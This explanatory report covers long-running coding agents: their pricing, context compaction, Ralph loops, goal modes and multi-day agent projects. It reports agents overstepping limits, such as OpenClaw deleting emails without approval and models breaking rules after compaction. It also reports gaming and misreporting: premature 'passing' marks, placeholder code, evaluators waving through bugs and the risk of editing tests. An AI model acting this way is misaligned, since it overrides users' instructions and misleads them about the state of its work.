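Companies also used long runs to distinguish their more expensive plans. Cursor restricted its long-running agents to the Ultra, Teams and Enterprise plans. Amplifying, which compares the costs of coding agents, lists Ultra at $200 a month and Teams at $40 per user, so someone on the $60 Pro+ plan had to pay more than three times as much to get the feature on an individual plan. One user in Cursor's forum worried about needing "a new Ultra sub every other day" just to test it. OpenAI distinguished its plans by working time, saying that Plus would cover "a few focused coding sessions each week" and Pro a full working week across several projects.

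Anthropic included Fable 5 in its paid plans at launch, but announced that subscribers would need to buy usage credits for it from 23 June, because it expected more demand than it could serve. It reversed much of this plan in July. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, reported that Max and Team Premium plans would include the model from 20 July, for up to half of their usage limits, while users on the $20 Pro plan would still need credits. Willison thought competition, mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had made the original plan untenable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model.

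Models below the top tier also handled long work. Anthropic promoted Opus 5, a cheaper line, as "powering long-running agents", and recommends Opus 5.5 over Fable 5.2 for most everyday coding. Customers divided their work in a similar way. Kaji's team tracks the cost per task and the share of tasks completed, and uses Fable 5 only where its extra ability changes the outcome.

Spending data suggest that Fable 5, Anthropic's flagship for long runs, was a minority choice. Willison cites figures from Ramp, a corporate credit card issuer, showing that Fable 5 accounted for 8.0% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026, and Opus 4.8 for 28.0%. He takes this as support for the idea that Fable's cost made it less popular. Anthropic had also suspended access to the model for a period after its launch, which may have kept some firms from using it.

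#### Cheaper re-reading

Cuts to the price of reading cached text helped long runs more than any other price change. Cached text is the repeated part of the prompt, for which providers charge a lower rate. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut that rate by 75%, from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens (KNTS, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 with stronger coding and lower cache costs*). With Fable 5.2, it cut the rate to $0.20 and reduced base prices by a fifth.

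In the earlier example of a hundred-step run, nearly all of the five million tokens the harness sends are repeats. Reading them from the cache would cost about $5 on Fable 5, $1.25 on Fable 5.1 and $1 on Fable 5.2.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates, based on four weeks of usage in August, that September's 75% cut in the price of cached reading saved about 25% on typical workloads and up to about 45% on highly agentic ones. Cached reading must therefore have made up about a third of the bill for a typical workload (0.25 / 0.75) and up to about 60% for a highly agentic one (0.45 / 0.75).

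The price cut looks like a deliberate effort to encourage long runs, but customer complaints could also explain it. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents the release as a response to customers' concerns and notes that the cut should make long-running agents cheaper. Customers already running agents for hours would have had the largest bills and the most reason to complain.

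### Did capability or marketing come first?

The rival explanation to commercial pressure is that models became able to work for longer, users wanted them to, and marketing departments described what had happened.

According to Alberti, Cognition was founded on the idea that agents should run in the cloud for hours, but for the first year the models weren't good enough. When Claude 3.6 Sonnet arrived in late 2024 and could handle tasks of several steps more reliably, use of Devin inside the company tripled. Users also built their own ways of keeping agents going, so at least some of the demand existed before OpenAI released its first goal mode at the end of April 2026. One person who replied to Cursor early that year had already experimented with "Ralph", a simple script that keeps restarting a coding agent.

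The advertised hours fit this explanation less well, because they didn't rise in step with capability. They jumped from 7 to 30 between May and September 2025 and then changed little, with 24 in November and 25 to 36 in February. METR's time horizons grew about fivefold between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, although METR changed its task set in between. A handful of best cases from three companies can't establish a trend, but they give little reason to treat the advertised hours as a measure of progress. Osmani's distinction implies that a developer can lengthen runs by improving the harness, without a better model.

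Better evidence would come from changes that affect only one of the possible causes. OpenAI could publish the distribution of Codex run lengths for the weeks around 21 May 2026, when goal mode stopped being experimental, for users who kept the same model. A sudden increase in long runs would suggest that the product and its promotion were responsible. If the same users' runs grew longer after a model release, with the harness and prices unchanged, capability would be the better explanation. The launch of Fable 5.1 doesn't isolate one cause, because Anthropic released a better model and cut the price of cached reading on the same day.

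Such records would not show whether users benefited. To test that, a developer could randomly assign similar tasks to agents with a one-hour limit and agents with no limit, then compare how much of the code was still in use a month later. If the unlimited agents did no better, the extra hours were mainly useful for publicity. Internal documents could also help, especially if they showed that a company had set a target in hours before it knew what the model could do in that time.

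One user on Cursor's forum made a rough comparison by giving the same small feature request to Cursor's long-running agent, with a three-hour limit, and to Claude Code. He wrote that the quality was "not very different" but that Cursor took much longer. He would gladly pay for more time if it reliably produced better work, but he did not yet trust that it did.

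## Continuing one run past the model's context window

When a run lasts for hours, the files, test logs and reasoning in its history eventually outgrow the context window. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026) demonstrates this with an Anthropic model that had to compare eight review articles on ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long. By the fifth model call, the prompt had reached 335,000 tokens, 96% of them from the articles. With a 200,000-token window, the server would have rejected the fourth call, ending the run.

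The model in the demonstration had a million-token window and finished its run. But a larger window only postpones the limit, and models recall details less reliably as the window fills, which researchers call context rot. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most coding harnesses wait until the window is 90% to 95% full before making room, but the default threshold in Anthropic's *Compaction* documentation is 150,000 tokens, even for models that accept a million.

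### Trimming, compaction, resets and notes

| Remedy | Trigger | What survives | What disappears | Can the agent get it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming old tool results | Token threshold | All messages, the record of each tool call, the latest results | The content of older results | Yes, by repeating the call |
| Compaction | Token threshold, or a request from the harness | A summary, sometimes with the latest messages in full | Exact wording, and whatever the summary omits | Only from files or a stored copy of the history |
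| Context reset | A rule in the harness, such as the end of a subtask | The handoff note and the files | The rest of the session's history | Only from files or a stored copy of the history |
| Notes in files | The model decides to write, or the harness prompts it to | Whatever the agent wrote down | Nothing, since notes free no space by themselves | Yes, by reading the file again |

Trimming takes the least compute of these methods because it needs no model call. The harness replaces the oldest tool results with a short placeholder and by default keeps the three most recent, as Anthropic's *Context editing* describes. The agent can reopen a file if it needs it again, but this works less well for a web page that has since changed or the log of a test that failed only once. Trimming also leaves the agent's reasoning and its conversation with the user at full length, and in a long run these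 can fill the window too.

Compaction shortens the agent's whole history. When Isabella He repeated the ageing task with compaction switched on, a summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced a history that included all eight articles. The summary contained three central facts included in the test, but none of three figures from appendix tables. The check was rough because it only involved searching the summary for strings such as "18" and "60". The agent could still have looked up the missing figures, but it wrote its final comparison without reopening any of the articles.

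Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes trimming and compaction as irreversible decisions, made when it is hard to know which tokens later steps will need. The harness can recover compacted messages only if it has stored them outside the context window, for example in a session log. In *Building an internal agent*, the blogger lethain saves the old history as a file, which helps only if the agent opens it. Salle and colleagues tested the same idea and found no improvement over an ordinary summary. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They used only three papers and ran each twice, so the fall may be noise.

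Some harnesses therefore reload material automatically. According to Anthropic, Claude Code re-reads up to five recently modified files after compaction, but restores only the path of any file over 5,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version for developers that keeps the latest messages word for word and can write the summary in the background while the agent works.

Notes are most useful when combined with the other remedies. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute, compacts at 90% of the window by default and first warns the model to save what it needs, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. The agent still has to judge what will matter later, as it does when writing a summary, but a note keeps its original wording because it isn't repeatedly summarized.

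### Context anxiety

A reset, which starts a new session from a handoff note, is the most drastic remedy. Anthropic says it adds coordination, token use and delay, but found it essential for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model estimated that it was near its context limit, it began to wrap up unfinished work, which developers nicknamed "context anxiety". Compaction alone did not fix this because it continued the same session with a shortened history, whereas a reset gave the model a clean start.

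Cognition saw the same behaviour when it rebuilt Devin on Sonnet 4.5. The model took shortcuts near the end of its context window and consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, as fischerafael relays in *The model that learned to worry*. To fix this, Cognition enabled a million-token window. The model's mistaken estimate may therefore have mattered more than the actual shortage of space.

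These reports seem to conflict with Anthropic's launch claim that Sonnet 4.5 maintained focus for more than 30 hours. Both could be true if the harness used for the 30-hour work relied on resets or something similar. The figure would then depend as much on the harness as on the model.

The early wrapping-up largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5. The Anthropic engineer who had relied on resets dropped them and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic later described the resets as having become "dead weight". This shows that a fix for one model can become needless overhead with the next, but the evidence is one company's experience with its own harness and includes no counts of how often either model stopped early.

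### Training a model to work across windows

In November 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. In Codex, the model compacts its session each time it approaches its context window limit, until the task is done.

A harness can make any model compact its context by telling it to summarise its work, but a model trained only within one window hasn't been trained to continue from its own summary. In training across windows, the model works, compacts, continues from what is left, and receives a reward that depends on the outcome of the whole task. A summary that omits something the model needs later makes the task more likely to fail, so training makes such summaries less common.

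OpenAI's announcement does not explain the procedure, so this paragraph describes a similar one at Cursor. Cassano and Rush's *Training Composer for longer horizons* describes how self-summarisation was made part of the reinforcement learning of Cursor's model Composer, which let the model learn from runs much longer than its window. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's own measurements, this halved the errors caused by compaction compared with a carefully engineered prompt, and used a fifth of the tokens. In one test, an early version of Composer 2 took 170 steps to get the video game Doom to compile for a different type of processor, and several times reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000.

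Rewarding a model for finishing a task doesn't necessarily teach it to remember how the user wanted the task done. For example, a summary could omit the user's instruction to leave the payments folder alone, and the tests might still pass.

OpenAI's current compaction, which its documentation demonstrates with models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, returns an encrypted item that carries state and reasoning forward. OpenAI describes the item as opaque and not meant for humans to interpret, so users can't check whether it contains a particular instruction. An example in OpenAI's reference pages keeps the user's full message beside the encrypted item. That would protect rules stated in the message, but the example has only one short message, so it is weak evidence of what happens in a session of several hours. Anthropic's summaries are readable text, and developers can replace the prompt that produces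 them.

Newer models also cope better with repeated compaction, at least as measured by task completion. Salle and colleagues forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, and GPT-5.4 held up even after 16 or more compactions. Scores for the older GPT-5.3-Codex declined from about the eighth compaction. The newer models may write better summaries or have had more training in continuing from them, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

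### How small losses add up

Suppose a run adds 5 million tokens of new text to its history, counting each token only once even if the harness re-sends it. The window holds 200,000 tokens, and each summary takes up 20,000. The first compaction comes after 200,000 tokens, and each later one comes after another 180,000 because the summary occupies the rest of the window. That makes 27 compactions.

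If each compaction keeps a given fact with probability 98%, and a lost fact never returns, the chance that the fact survives the whole run is

0.98²⁷ ≈ 0.58

Even if each summary almost always preserves a particular fact, repeated compaction loses that fact in about four runs out of ten. With a million-token window, the same run needs only five compactions, and the fact survives in 90% of runs.

Re-reading files preserves a fact much more reliably than a larger window does. If the fact is in a file that the agent reads after every compaction, any loss lasts only until the next reading. Even if the agent reads the file after only 90% of compactions, the probability that it has the fact after the last one is about 99.8%, compared with 58% for a fact that exists only in the conversation. This is because a missed reading rarely coincides with a loss, and the next reading restores the fact.

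The 98% is an assumption, and real losses are less regular. Salle and colleagues measured them on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Three rules told the agent not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. About 69% of the rules therefore survived the first compaction, and about 36% remained after the tenth. If every compaction had removed the same share of rules as the first, fewer than 3% would have remained after the tenth.

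On average, GPT-5.3-Codex left 2.73 of the three rules out of each summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. Part of the rise over a run could reflect this difference between models, since the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold and may account for most of the late summaries. The experiment used an open-source harness's summary prompt, so it didn't test OpenAI's own compaction.

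### Lost rules and objectives

The best-known failure happened outside coding. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction", she wrote in a post quoted by Willison. It then trashed and archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

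Yue's explanation was her own diagnosis, but *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the failure with a small open model. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the user's instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction only reduced the number to 13. In one session, the summary had also recast the task as deleting promotional email, so compaction can change the task as well as drop instructions.

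An agent can also lose its objective. *Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) lists a reported problem in Codex in which compaction may drop the prompts that keep the agent working towards its goal. In an unattended run, the user might not notice for hours.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that omitting a rule from the summary causes the violation. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later asked them to break it. None did with the full history in view, but after one compaction they broke the rule in 30% of cases. Chen also edited the summary by hand for one model, GLM-5.1, which broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when it was restored. Models mostly kept to widely shared norms, such as protecting personal data, even when the summary omitted them. The violations mainly involved rules specific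 to one organisation, which a model can't know from training.

Chen deliberately used very short summaries. Lowering the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23%.

Estimates of how often rules disappear vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept 17% of user constraints on average, while Salle and colleagues found 81% in 44 real Claude Code sessions. Wang's team mostly tested smaller open models, and in two of its three settings it placed the rule at the start of a history stitched together from unrelated conversations. The 81% figure is the better guide to current coding products because it comes from people using one. However, it covers only the first compaction after each instruction, and a run lasting days may go through dozens.

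The loss rate also varied by type of instruction. The summaries in those sessions lost 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. The finished code gives an agent some evidence of what the user wanted built, but much less of what the user had forbidden.

The remedy adds little overhead when the harness can identify which text is a rule. Chen re-inserted the rule after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens, and violations returned to zero. Wang's team had a separate program collect the user's constraints and append them to each summary, which preserved over 90% of them. Claude Code users can put a lasting rule in the project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, which survives compaction. An instruction typed hours into a run is not protected this way unless the user or the agent copies it into that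 file.

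## Harnesses that chain many sessions into one task

Compaction lets a single session continue past the context window limit. A harness can instead divide a task among many sessions, each starting with an empty window. The agent in each new session then has to find out what earlier sessions did, and something has to determine when to stop. Designs published between July 2025 and September 2026 differ mainly in how they do these two things.

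### The Ralph loop

The simplest design is a script that keeps giving the same instructions to a new session. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley named it after Ralph Wiggum, a hapless boy in *The Simpsons*, and published it in July 2025, according to HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph*. In pseudocode, with a check that ends it:

```
repeat:
    start a new session with an empty context window
    give it the instructions in PROMPT.md
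    wait until the agent stops
    run the check (for example, the whole test suite)
until the check passes
```

The original loop, which Huntley gives in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, is a single line of shell script without the check, so it restarts the agent until somebody stops it. Testing happens inside each session, where the prompt tells the agent to test whatever it has just changed. If a test fails, the agent goes back to fix the code. Huntley calls this "backpressure".

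Each session reads the specifications and a to-do list from files, picks the most important item, implements and tests it, updates the list and saves the code. Huntley insists on one item per session because he gets worse results as the context window fills. He used the loop to build a programming language called CURSED.

He reports that agents searched the code, missed a function that already existed and wrote it again. They also wrote placeholder code that compiled but did very little, even when the prompt forbade this in capital letters. On some mornings the project no longer compiled, and he had to choose between throwing away the night's work and writing new prompts to rescue it. He also took a month to notice that his own specification defined the same keyword twice, for opposing purposes. A loop that runs too long can also add features nobody asked for, such as post-quantum cryptography.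 HumanLayer calls this "overbaking".

Ralph therefore needed a lot of supervision. Huntley watched the output for bad habits, adjusted the prompt and repeatedly deleted the to-do list so that the agent would write a new one. He recommends the loop only for new projects, expects it to get them about 90% done, and says experienced engineers still have to guide it.

A Claude Code plugin named after Ralph keeps one session going with compaction, according to *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), a talk by two Anthropic employees. When the agent tries to stop, the plugin sends it back to work unless it has met an agreed completion condition or reached a maximum number of iterations. The plugin therefore has a stopping rule, which Huntley's script lacks, but it doesn't provide the fresh context that he considered essential.

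### A feature list and one feature per session

Ralph's agents write their own to-do list and can rewrite it at any time. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (26 November 2025) describes a harness that fixes the list at the start. The test task was to build a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, failed in two ways. It tried to build everything at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, a session would see how much already existed and declare the job done.

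In the new design, the first session only prepares the work. This "initializer" writes:

- a list of more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it and each marked as failing
- a script that starts the application
- a progress file for notes to later sessions
- a first commit in Git, the system that records every version of the code.

In each later session, an agent reads the notes and the Git history, starts the application and checks that its basic functions still work. It then picks one failing feature, builds it, tests it, marks it as passing, commits the code and updates the notes. The initializer and the later agents have the same tools and system prompt, and differ only in their first instruction.

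An agent that might have declared the work finished now starts its session with a long list of failing features. But the agent itself still marks features as passing, and Anthropic found that it often did so too early. It would run small tests on the code without noticing that the feature didn't work in the browser. Giving the agent a tool for operating a browser helped greatly, though the tool couldn't show it the browser's own alert windows, and features that used those windows tended to have more bugs.

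Anthropic also strongly warned the agents not to delete or edit the tests. It stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. Neither measure prevents an agent from changing the list. Wilson also pointed out in the 2026 talk that if the initializer makes a poor design decision, hundreds of entries in a fixed list can require later sessions to carry it out.

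### Planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published a three-agent design by Prithvi Rajasekaran. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) identifies him as an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, leaving out most technical detail because an early technical mistake would affect everything built on it. The generator writes the code one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. The evaluator tests the result.

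Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agree on a "sprint contract" that defines when the work is done. The generator writes a file proposing what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator can object that the scope is too large, the tests are too weak or an unusual case is missing. The two exchange files until they agree, and then the generator starts coding. The contract for one sprint, which covered the level editor of a game-making program, had 27 criteria.

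The evaluator then tests the running program by clicking through its pages with a browser tool and checking the server and database. It grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a description of what went wrong.

This worked only after several rounds of tuning. In early runs, the evaluator found real bugs, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgments a human reviewer would not have made, and rewrote the prompt accordingly. Even the tuned evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features.

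Rajasekaran had first tried the generator and evaluator on web page design, with 5 to 15 rounds per page and runs of up to four hours. In one case, the generator discarded nine rounds of work on a museum website and rebuilt it as a three-dimensional gallery. The evaluator's scores generally rose from round to round, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

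#### The game-maker comparison

To compare the harness with a single agent, Rajasekaran gave both the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. Both used Opus 4.5. The harness ran for about six hours and cost about $200, according to Prabaker. Anthropic says this was over 20 times the cost of the single agent.

The single agent's program looked plausible at first, with editors for levels and characters, although the layout wasted space. When Rajasekaran started a game, the characters appeared but nothing responded to the keyboard, because the agent hadn't properly connected the characters to the part of the program that runs the game.

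The harness produced a more polished program with a playable game. The planner had turned the request into 16 features, including sound and an AI assistant for designing levels, spread over ten sprints. The character still sank into a platform after landing on it, and one wall was too high to jump over. The evaluator had caught other faults, including one in how the server handled requests, which the automated tests had missed.

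This is one case, judged by the person who designed the harness. The harness also had a longer specification and over 20 times the budget, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the design from that of spending more. A fairer test would have given the single agent another $190 and told it to keep improving its program.

### Goal mode

Goal mode built the loop into the products. Willison described the version that OpenAI added to Codex in April 2026 as the company's own take on Ralph. However, a goal belongs to one session, so goal mode chains turns and relies on compaction when the context window fills.

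OpenAI's *Follow a goal* advises users to name one objective, one stopping condition and the commands that prove progress. For a migration, the stopping condition might be that the new system passes its tests and the user can still go back to the old one. erbanku's *Codex /goal Implementation* explains that Codex stores the goal in a small database outside the conversation. The agent can mark the goal as complete, but it can't pause or resume it.

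*Codex CLI /goal* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the harness inserts a prompt between turns telling the agent to break the objective into testable parts and check each against files, command output or test results. If the token budget is nearly used up, a different prompt tells the agent to summarise what it has done and what remains, and not to start anything substantial. *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that the agent can also report that an outside obstacle has blocked the goal.

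In Claude Code, a second model checks after each turn whether the agent should continue. The harness sends this small, fast model the user's completion condition and the conversation so far, and the model returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible" with a short reason. If the condition isn't yet met, the harness gives the agent the reason as guidance for the next turn. If the agent goes several turns without using a tool, the harness stops the loop and returns control to the user.

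| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the goal is met | The agent doing the work | A separate small model that reads the conversation |
| How the user limits the run | Optional token budget | A clause in the condition, such as "stop after 20 turns" |
| Pausing | The user can pause and resume | The harness pauses after errors such as a usage limit |
| Reopening a session | A paused goal stays paused unless the user resumes it | An active goal continues, with its turn count and timer reset |

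A later version of Codex added the rule for paused goals. Vaughan explains that it stops users from accidentally restarting an expensive goal when they reopen a session for something else. Anthropic also had to handle the opposite problem, an agent that waits too long. If a background task has delayed the check for 30 minutes, Claude Code prompts the agent to look at the task's output and stop the task if it is stuck.

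Cursor added its own /goal command on 19 August 2026, after a user had asked in *Add Autonomous "Goal Mode" Similar to Claude Code's /goal* for a feature like Anthropic's. The agent works until the objective is "fully complete", but Cursor's announcement doesn't specify what determines completion. Users can send corrections during the run, as in Claude Code. In *Goal command on cli*, chrwc reported that a goal had run for a day while the user could see only the growing charges, and that it stopped after the user swore at it.

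The wording of a goal can also skew an agent's work. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the security firm used Codex goals to look for bugs in open-source software. When a goal asked for both bugs and high test coverage, the agent did far better on one than the other. In the compression library zlib, it kept returning to the same part of the code. The firm now gives each agent one outcome and a file that defines what counts as a valid bug.

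### Harness-of-Harness

*Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether an elaborate loop is better than running an agent for longer. Its system, HoH, runs an existing coding agent in three roles. A planner reads the specification and the latest test report, then chooses one small improvement. A developer implements and tests it. A tester examines a frozen copy of the program, which it can run but not change, and writes the report for the next loop. All three use the same model and underlying harness.

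Yan and colleagues compared three loops of HoH with one ordinary pass by the same agent. GameCraft-Bench tasks require building playable games, FrontierSWE contains hard programming and research tasks, and ProgramBench is the program-rebuilding test from the compaction experiments.

| Agent and model | GameCraft-Bench, score out of 100 | FrontierSWE, mean reward | ProgramBench, tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
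| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 49.6 → 71.5 | 0.31 → 0.54 | 60.4% → 66.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.9 → 49.0 | 0.23 → 0.31 | 45.3% → 57.6% |
| Pi, MiniMax-M3 | 42.2 → 58.8 | 0.26 → 0.55 | 35.8% → 52.7% |

The table overstates what the design itself contributes, because HoH's three loops use more computation than the ordinary agent's single pass. On GameCraft-Bench, HoH with Codex used 8.4 million tokens per task, compared with 2.6 million for the ordinary agent. Yan and colleagues therefore told the ordinary agent to keep improving its game for two more passes. Its score rose from 49.6 to 58.2, so extra passes alone produced about 40% of HoH's gain. After two loops, HoH scored 64.8 with 5.7 million tokens, fewer than the 6.3 million the ordinary agent had used to reach 58.2.

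Much of HoH's advantage was already present after a single loop, when it led by 10 points. The tester in that loop starts work only after the developer has finished, so the lead must come from the planning or from the developer's instructions. The tester's reports mattered in later loops, and the final score was 6.3 points lower when the planner didn't receive them.

With Codex on FrontierSWE, the improvement continued over ten loops, although the ninth version did slightly better than the tenth. Each version's score was how often it beat the others from the same experiment, so the scores show that later versions were usually better but not by how much.

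Yan and colleagues also ran HoH for several days on a first-person shooter called *Fusepoint*, using Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents started with a requirements document and an empty folder. Across 70 loops, humans intervened only to restore network or model access. The system recorded 81 issues and closed 65 of them. It had to reopen 17 issues because a later change broke something the tester had already verified, which shows why a long run needs to keep testing old features as well as new ones. The counts come from the system's own tester, so they don't measure how many faults a human player would find.

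### Which parts a better model makes unnecessary

Anthropic concludes from its work on harnesses that each part of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own, and that these assumptions can become outdated when a new model arrives. Rajasekaran tested this by simplifying the three-agent harness, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during that work.

| Part of the harness | Weakness it assumes | What happened to it |
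|---|---|---|
| Context resets | The model rushes to finish near its context limit | Dropped with Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints | The model loses coherence on a large build | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluation after every sprint | The model's mistakes accumulate unnoticed | Moved to the end of the build with Opus 4.6 |
| Planner | The model starts coding without a specification and builds too little | Kept |

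Rajasekaran first tried to find out which parts of the harness mattered by removing most of them at once, but couldn't match the original results or tell which missing part was responsible. Removing one part at a time worked better. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that many harnesses combine design choices in ways that make them hard to vary separately, so it uses a new harness built from scratch.

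The simplified harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The generator worked coherently for over two hours without sprints. The evaluator still found important gaps, such as a recording button that recorded nothing and audio clips that the user couldn't drag. Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when a task is harder than the model can reliably manage alone.

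The evidence for this is informal. The music program and the game maker were different tasks, so the lower cost doesn't show that the simpler harness does the same work for less. Anthropic's staff also disagree about which model made resets unnecessary. Rajasekaran credits Opus 4.5 in the post, but Prabaker said in the talk that Opus 4.5 still had the problem and Opus 4.6 did not.

HoH's results only partly support the idea that better models need less harness. On ProgramBench, the configuration with the highest starting score gained the least, 6 points compared with 12 and 17 for the others. But on GameCraft-Bench, the same configuration gained almost 22 points, about as much as the weakest one. Working in small increments and testing repeatedly may still help a strong model when the task leaves enough room for improvement.

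### An agent that judges its own work

All these designs need a way to decide when the work is finished, and models tend to judge their own output too generously. Rajasekaran found that agents confidently praised work that a human would consider obviously mediocre. The bias was strongest in design, where no test gives a definite answer, but it also appeared in tasks with checkable results. A separate evaluator is still a language model and inclined to favour model output, but Rajasekaran found it much easier to make that evaluator sceptical than to make a generator criticise its own work.

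Codex's goal mode uses the harder of these two approaches. Under its prompt, the agent must provide evidence for each requirement, but the same agent also decides whether that evidence is good enough. Claude Code avoids this conflict by using a separate judge. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* quotes the Claude Code team's explanation that, with clear criteria, the working agent doesn't have to decide what is "good enough".

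The separate judge is seriously limited, though, because it can't run commands or open files and has access only to what the working agent has put into the conversation. This is enough when the agent runs the tests and their output appears there. If the condition is that a page should look right, the judge may have only the agent's description to go on. Even a limit of 20 turns depends on the agent reporting its progress and the judge reading it correctly, whereas the software counts the tokens for a Codex budget.

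Checking after every turn also creates many opportunities to stop too early. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts unfinished work 2% of the time. Over 20 checks, the chance of at least one such mistake is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

At an error rate of 5%, the chance is 64%. These figures assume mistakes are independent. Real mistakes probably cluster around vague conditions, which would make early stops less common on clear goals and more common on vague ones. OpenAI and Anthropic don't report error rates in their guides to goal mode, so users can't tell which product's judge is more reliable.

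An evaluator that operates the program sees more than one that reads a conversation, but it can miss the same problems as the generator. Claude could work every control in the music program but couldn't hear the result, and people who listened thought the music was poor. HoH's tester can't quietly repair the program it is examining, but it runs on the same model as the developer and may overlook the same mistakes.

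Claude Code users can set up a Stop hook, which runs a script whenever the agent tries to stop. The agent can't persuade an ordinary script to approve bad work, but the script checks only what its author thought to include, and an agent with write access to the tests could change them until they pass. Anthropic therefore suggests adding constraints to a goal, such as a rule that the agent must not modify any other test file. In Claude Code's goal mode, the small model also has to judge from the conversation whether the agent obeyed that rule.

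## What runs of days and weeks produced

Four projects from 2026 have accounts detailed enough to show what agents made over days or weeks of work. The main accounts all come from companies with an interest in the outcome. One of these companies, Asana, makes work-management software and wrote its account as part of a partnership with OpenAI.

| Project | Agents | Duration | Reported cost | What people did | Result |
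|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's web browser (January) | Hundreds | About a week | None published | Designed the harness and its prompts | Over a million lines of code, an incomplete browser |
| Anthropic's C compiler (February) | 16 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Wrote the tests and kept improving them | 100,000 lines that can compile Linux |
| Anthropic's physics solver (March) | One, with subagents as needed | A few days | None published | Wrote the plan, checked in occasionally | Within 1% of a standard program on its main outputs |
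| Asana's test migration (August) | Up to four | Two weeks | About $12,000 | Checked twice a day, reviewed every change | Old testing library gone |

### Cursor's browser

Cursor wanted to know whether many agents could work together to complete a project that would take a human team months. Most of what it learned was about coordination. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes two coordination schemes that failed before a third worked.

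At first all agents had equal status. Each looked in a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its own entry. A lock was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task by letting only one change the file at a time. But agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and some changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents got about as much done as two or three, because most were waiting.

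Cursor then let every agent read the file freely and rejected an agent's change only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents started making small, safe changes and none took on the difficult parts of the project, so the work went on for long periods without progress.

The scheme that worked separates planning from coding. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Workers each complete one task without coordinating with other workers, then add their changes to a shared version of the code. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Cursor also tried an "integrator" that checked quality and resolved conflicts between changes, but dropped it because it delayed the other agents and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

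Lin found OpenAI's GPT-5.2 much better at staying on course than Claude Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts. He considers the prompts more important than either the model or the harness. Even in the final version, some agents ran for far too long, and the system needed periodic fresh starts to counter drift.

The agents wrote the million lines, across about 1,000 files, in close to a week. There is less evidence of how well the browser works. Cursor's chief executive said it "kind of works", and Jonas Nelle, a Cursor engineer, told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". Goldman calls the project buggy and incomplete. Willison was still impressed. He had predicted that somebody would build a browser largely with AI by 2029, and now thought he might have been off by three years.

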